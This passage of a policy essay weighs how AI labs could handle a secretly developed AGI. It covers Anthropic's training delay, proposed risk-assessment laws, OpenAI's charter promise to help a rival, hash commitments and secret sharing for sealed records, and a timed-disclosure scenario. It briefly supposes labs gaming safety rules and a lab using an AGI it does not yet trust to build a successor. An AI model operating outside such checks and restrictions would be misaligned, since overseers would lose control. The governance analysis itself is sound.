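Without a wait, the lab would in theory finish an unlimited number of models by day 240. Real research would hit other obstacles first, such as a shortage of chips. The table also assumes that the lab makes no progress while it waits. In practice, the lab could continue with its older models, so a wait would slow it less than the table shows.

A lab could weaken the rule by improving its AGI in many small updates, none large enough to count as a new frontier model. It could also describe capability research as safety research. A study of how models plan ahead, for example, might help researchers detect deception and also build models that plan better. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which of its research counts as safety research.

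Amodei's proposed law would be much harder for a secretive lab to avoid. It would require risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before release. Regulators could then block training or internal use. A lab could still hide its AGI from the public, but it could not lawfully hide it from the regulator. California's law, by contrast, requires only confidential summaries of internal risks.

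Outsiders can't fully verify the current delay because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. But the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and since a false statement there could bring legal penalties, the delay is probably real. The delay didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

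Investors didn't seem to expect the delay to hurt the company much. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. This is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Mowshowitz supports requiring risk assessments, but he doubts that a law could describe them well enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He also thinks audits would need real consequences. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause if every developer, including those in China, took part. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but that reason would not apply to a pause that included them. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

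Others object to giving the government this power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei plans to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also relays his complaint that only big companies can afford the lawyers such rules require. His worry about officials is reasonable, given that the government's letter to Anthropic in June took effect the same evening. A published procedure with a right of appeal would be safer.

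A delay by one company also does nothing to slow its rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promises in its charter to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI instead of competing with it. If the company kept this promise, a lab could tell OpenAI about its progress and get help instead of faster competition. The lab would have to disclose enough to show that it was close to AGI and took safety seriously, but it could do so privately.

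OpenAI doesn't appear to have withdrawn the clause, but there is little sign that it would act on it. In their November statement, Altman and Brockman support a competitive industry in which many companies succeed and don't mention helping a leader. OpenAI would also decide whether the other lab was close enough and safe enough. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so no lab could know beforehand what help it would get.

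The charter describes a situation with one clear leader. When the top American companies are only a few months apart, each can claim to be as close to AGI as the others. OpenAI has called GPT-6 Astra part of an "AGI era", so it is hard to imagine the company conceding to Anthropic.

A useful version would be a contract signed before anyone knew which lab was ahead. The contract could have an independent panel decide when a lab had won, and specify how many chips and safety researchers the other labs would lend the winner. This arrangement would still leave power in few hands, because two leading labs working together would face less competition than either does now. It might also break competition law. In his September essay, Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies would need government support for this reason.

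### Sealed records and mutual checks

A lab might publish its method early because it fears that someone else will get the credit. This was one of the worries in Joliot's laboratory in 1939. That October, after war had begun, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski wrote down their ideas on sustaining a chain reaction and deposited them in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. The academy opened it after the war. The deposit let them prove what they had known in 1939 while keeping it secret from Germany.

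An AI lab can commit to its results without revealing them or depositing them with an academy. It puts its test results and a description of its method in a file, adds a long random number, runs the file through a hash function, and publishes the short string of characters that the function produces. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, and the random number stops rivals from testing guesses about the file's contents. When the lab later publishes the file, anyone can run the same function and check that the string matches, which it won't if the lab has changed even one letter.

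This proves that the file existed on that date, but not that its contents are true. A lab could seal invented results, so an embedded evaluator should check and sign them first. The lab could also seal many contradictory files and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. With five yes-or-no predictions, 32 files would cover every possibility. To prevent this, the lab could number its files and promise to open all of them. If it published a string every Monday, with or without news, rivals could not infer a breakthrough from the timing.

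A sealed record protects the lab's credit and makes it harder to rewrite the history of its decisions. But it doesn't warn anyone of danger while sealed, and the lab could destroy the file instead of opening it. One remedy is to give copies of the encrypted file to trustees and divide the key among them, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. With five trustees, the lab can arrange that any three can open the file together while any two learn nothing. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of leaking their part, the chance that at least three do is about 0.1%, compared with 5% if a single trustee held the whole key. The trustees could agree to open the file on a fixed date, or sooner if an evaluator reported that the lab was ignoring a serious danger.

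Labs could also compare their progress without revealing it publicly. A neutral office could ask the evaluators embedded at each company whether their company's best system had passed an agreed set of tests, then tell each company only how many had passed. A lab with a secret AGI would learn whether others faced the same choice, which it needs to know to correct for the unilateralist's curse. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how two millionaires can use cryptography to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth, and two labs could compare test scores in the same way. Either lab could still lie about its score, so evaluators would need to certify the scores.

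METR couldn't easily act as this office today. Its team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements with the company, and METR researchers on other projects can't see what that team is doing. Companies would have to change such agreements to let evaluators answer even one shared question.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict dangerous deployments. OpenAI also suggested that developers agree on a maximum yearly rate of progress. International inspections could reassure China that an American lab wasn't secretly building a superintelligence, which a private deal between American companies couldn't do.

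The hardest part is giving foreign inspectors enough access, because they could pass what they learned to their own governments. An American lab might also need a licence to show them anything, as Anthropic did in June to let its own foreign employees use its models. Starting with records of safety tests and incidents would be easier, because they reveal less about how to build the system. But those records wouldn't prove that the lab had disclosed every system it had.

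### A lab with a six-month lead

A hypothetical lab is 26 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and needs 20 weeks to make its AGI safe. It prepared while its systems were weaker, so evaluators already work inside the company, five trustees are ready, and the lab has written down the tests that would make it change its behaviour.

When a new system passes those tests, the lab restricts the system's permissions the same day. It stops using the system for capability research and starts a 90-day wait. It also seals a record of the results, its safety plan and the date it will tell the public. The evaluators sign the record and begin their own tests.

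In the first week, the lab tells the White House, CAISI, senior members of both parties in Congress, and a few experts abroad that the system exists and how it performed, but not how the lab built it. The neutral office asks whether any other company has passed the same tests. If one has, the lab has no lead, and the labs should start negotiating immediately.

Otherwise the lab spends the next few weeks securing the weights and letting the evaluators check whether the system is AGI. In week 8 the lab announces the system's existence, the evaluators' findings, the known safety failures and its plans. It gives its rivals whatever safety techniques are ready but keeps the weights and the method secret.

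The best time for the announcement depends on how much faster the rival would then work. The rival reaches AGI in these weeks:

| Increase in the rival's speed | Announcement on day 1 | Announcement in week 8 | Announcement in week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 25% | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| 50% | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| 100% | 13 | 17 | 23 |

If the rival speeds up by 25%, the lab can finish its 20 weeks of safety work even if it announces on the first day. If the rival speeds up by 50%, the lab loses the last three weeks of that work by announcing immediately, but has just enough time to finish if it waits until week 8. If rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, as Kokotajlo believes, the real speedup would be small, near the top of the table.

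If nobody leaked the secret, staying silent until week 20 would give the lab more time in every case except the first. But outsiders would have 12 fewer weeks to find mistakes and prepare. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to understand and adapt. If the secret leaked in week 10, the lab would also have to explain both the AGI and why it had kept quiet about it.

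The 90-day wait ends in week 13, seven weeks before the safety work does. The lab should therefore extend the wait unless the evaluators find the remaining work unnecessary. Meanwhile, it tries to get its rivals to accept the same wait and a common limit on the next generation of systems.

If its rivals agree, the lab no longer has to finish its safety work before they catch up. If they refuse and the safety work is late, the lab must either use an AGI it doesn't yet trust to help build a successor or let a rival pass it. The lab should record which it would do in the sealed plan on the first day, before it knows how close the rival is, and let the evaluators publish any departure from that choice.
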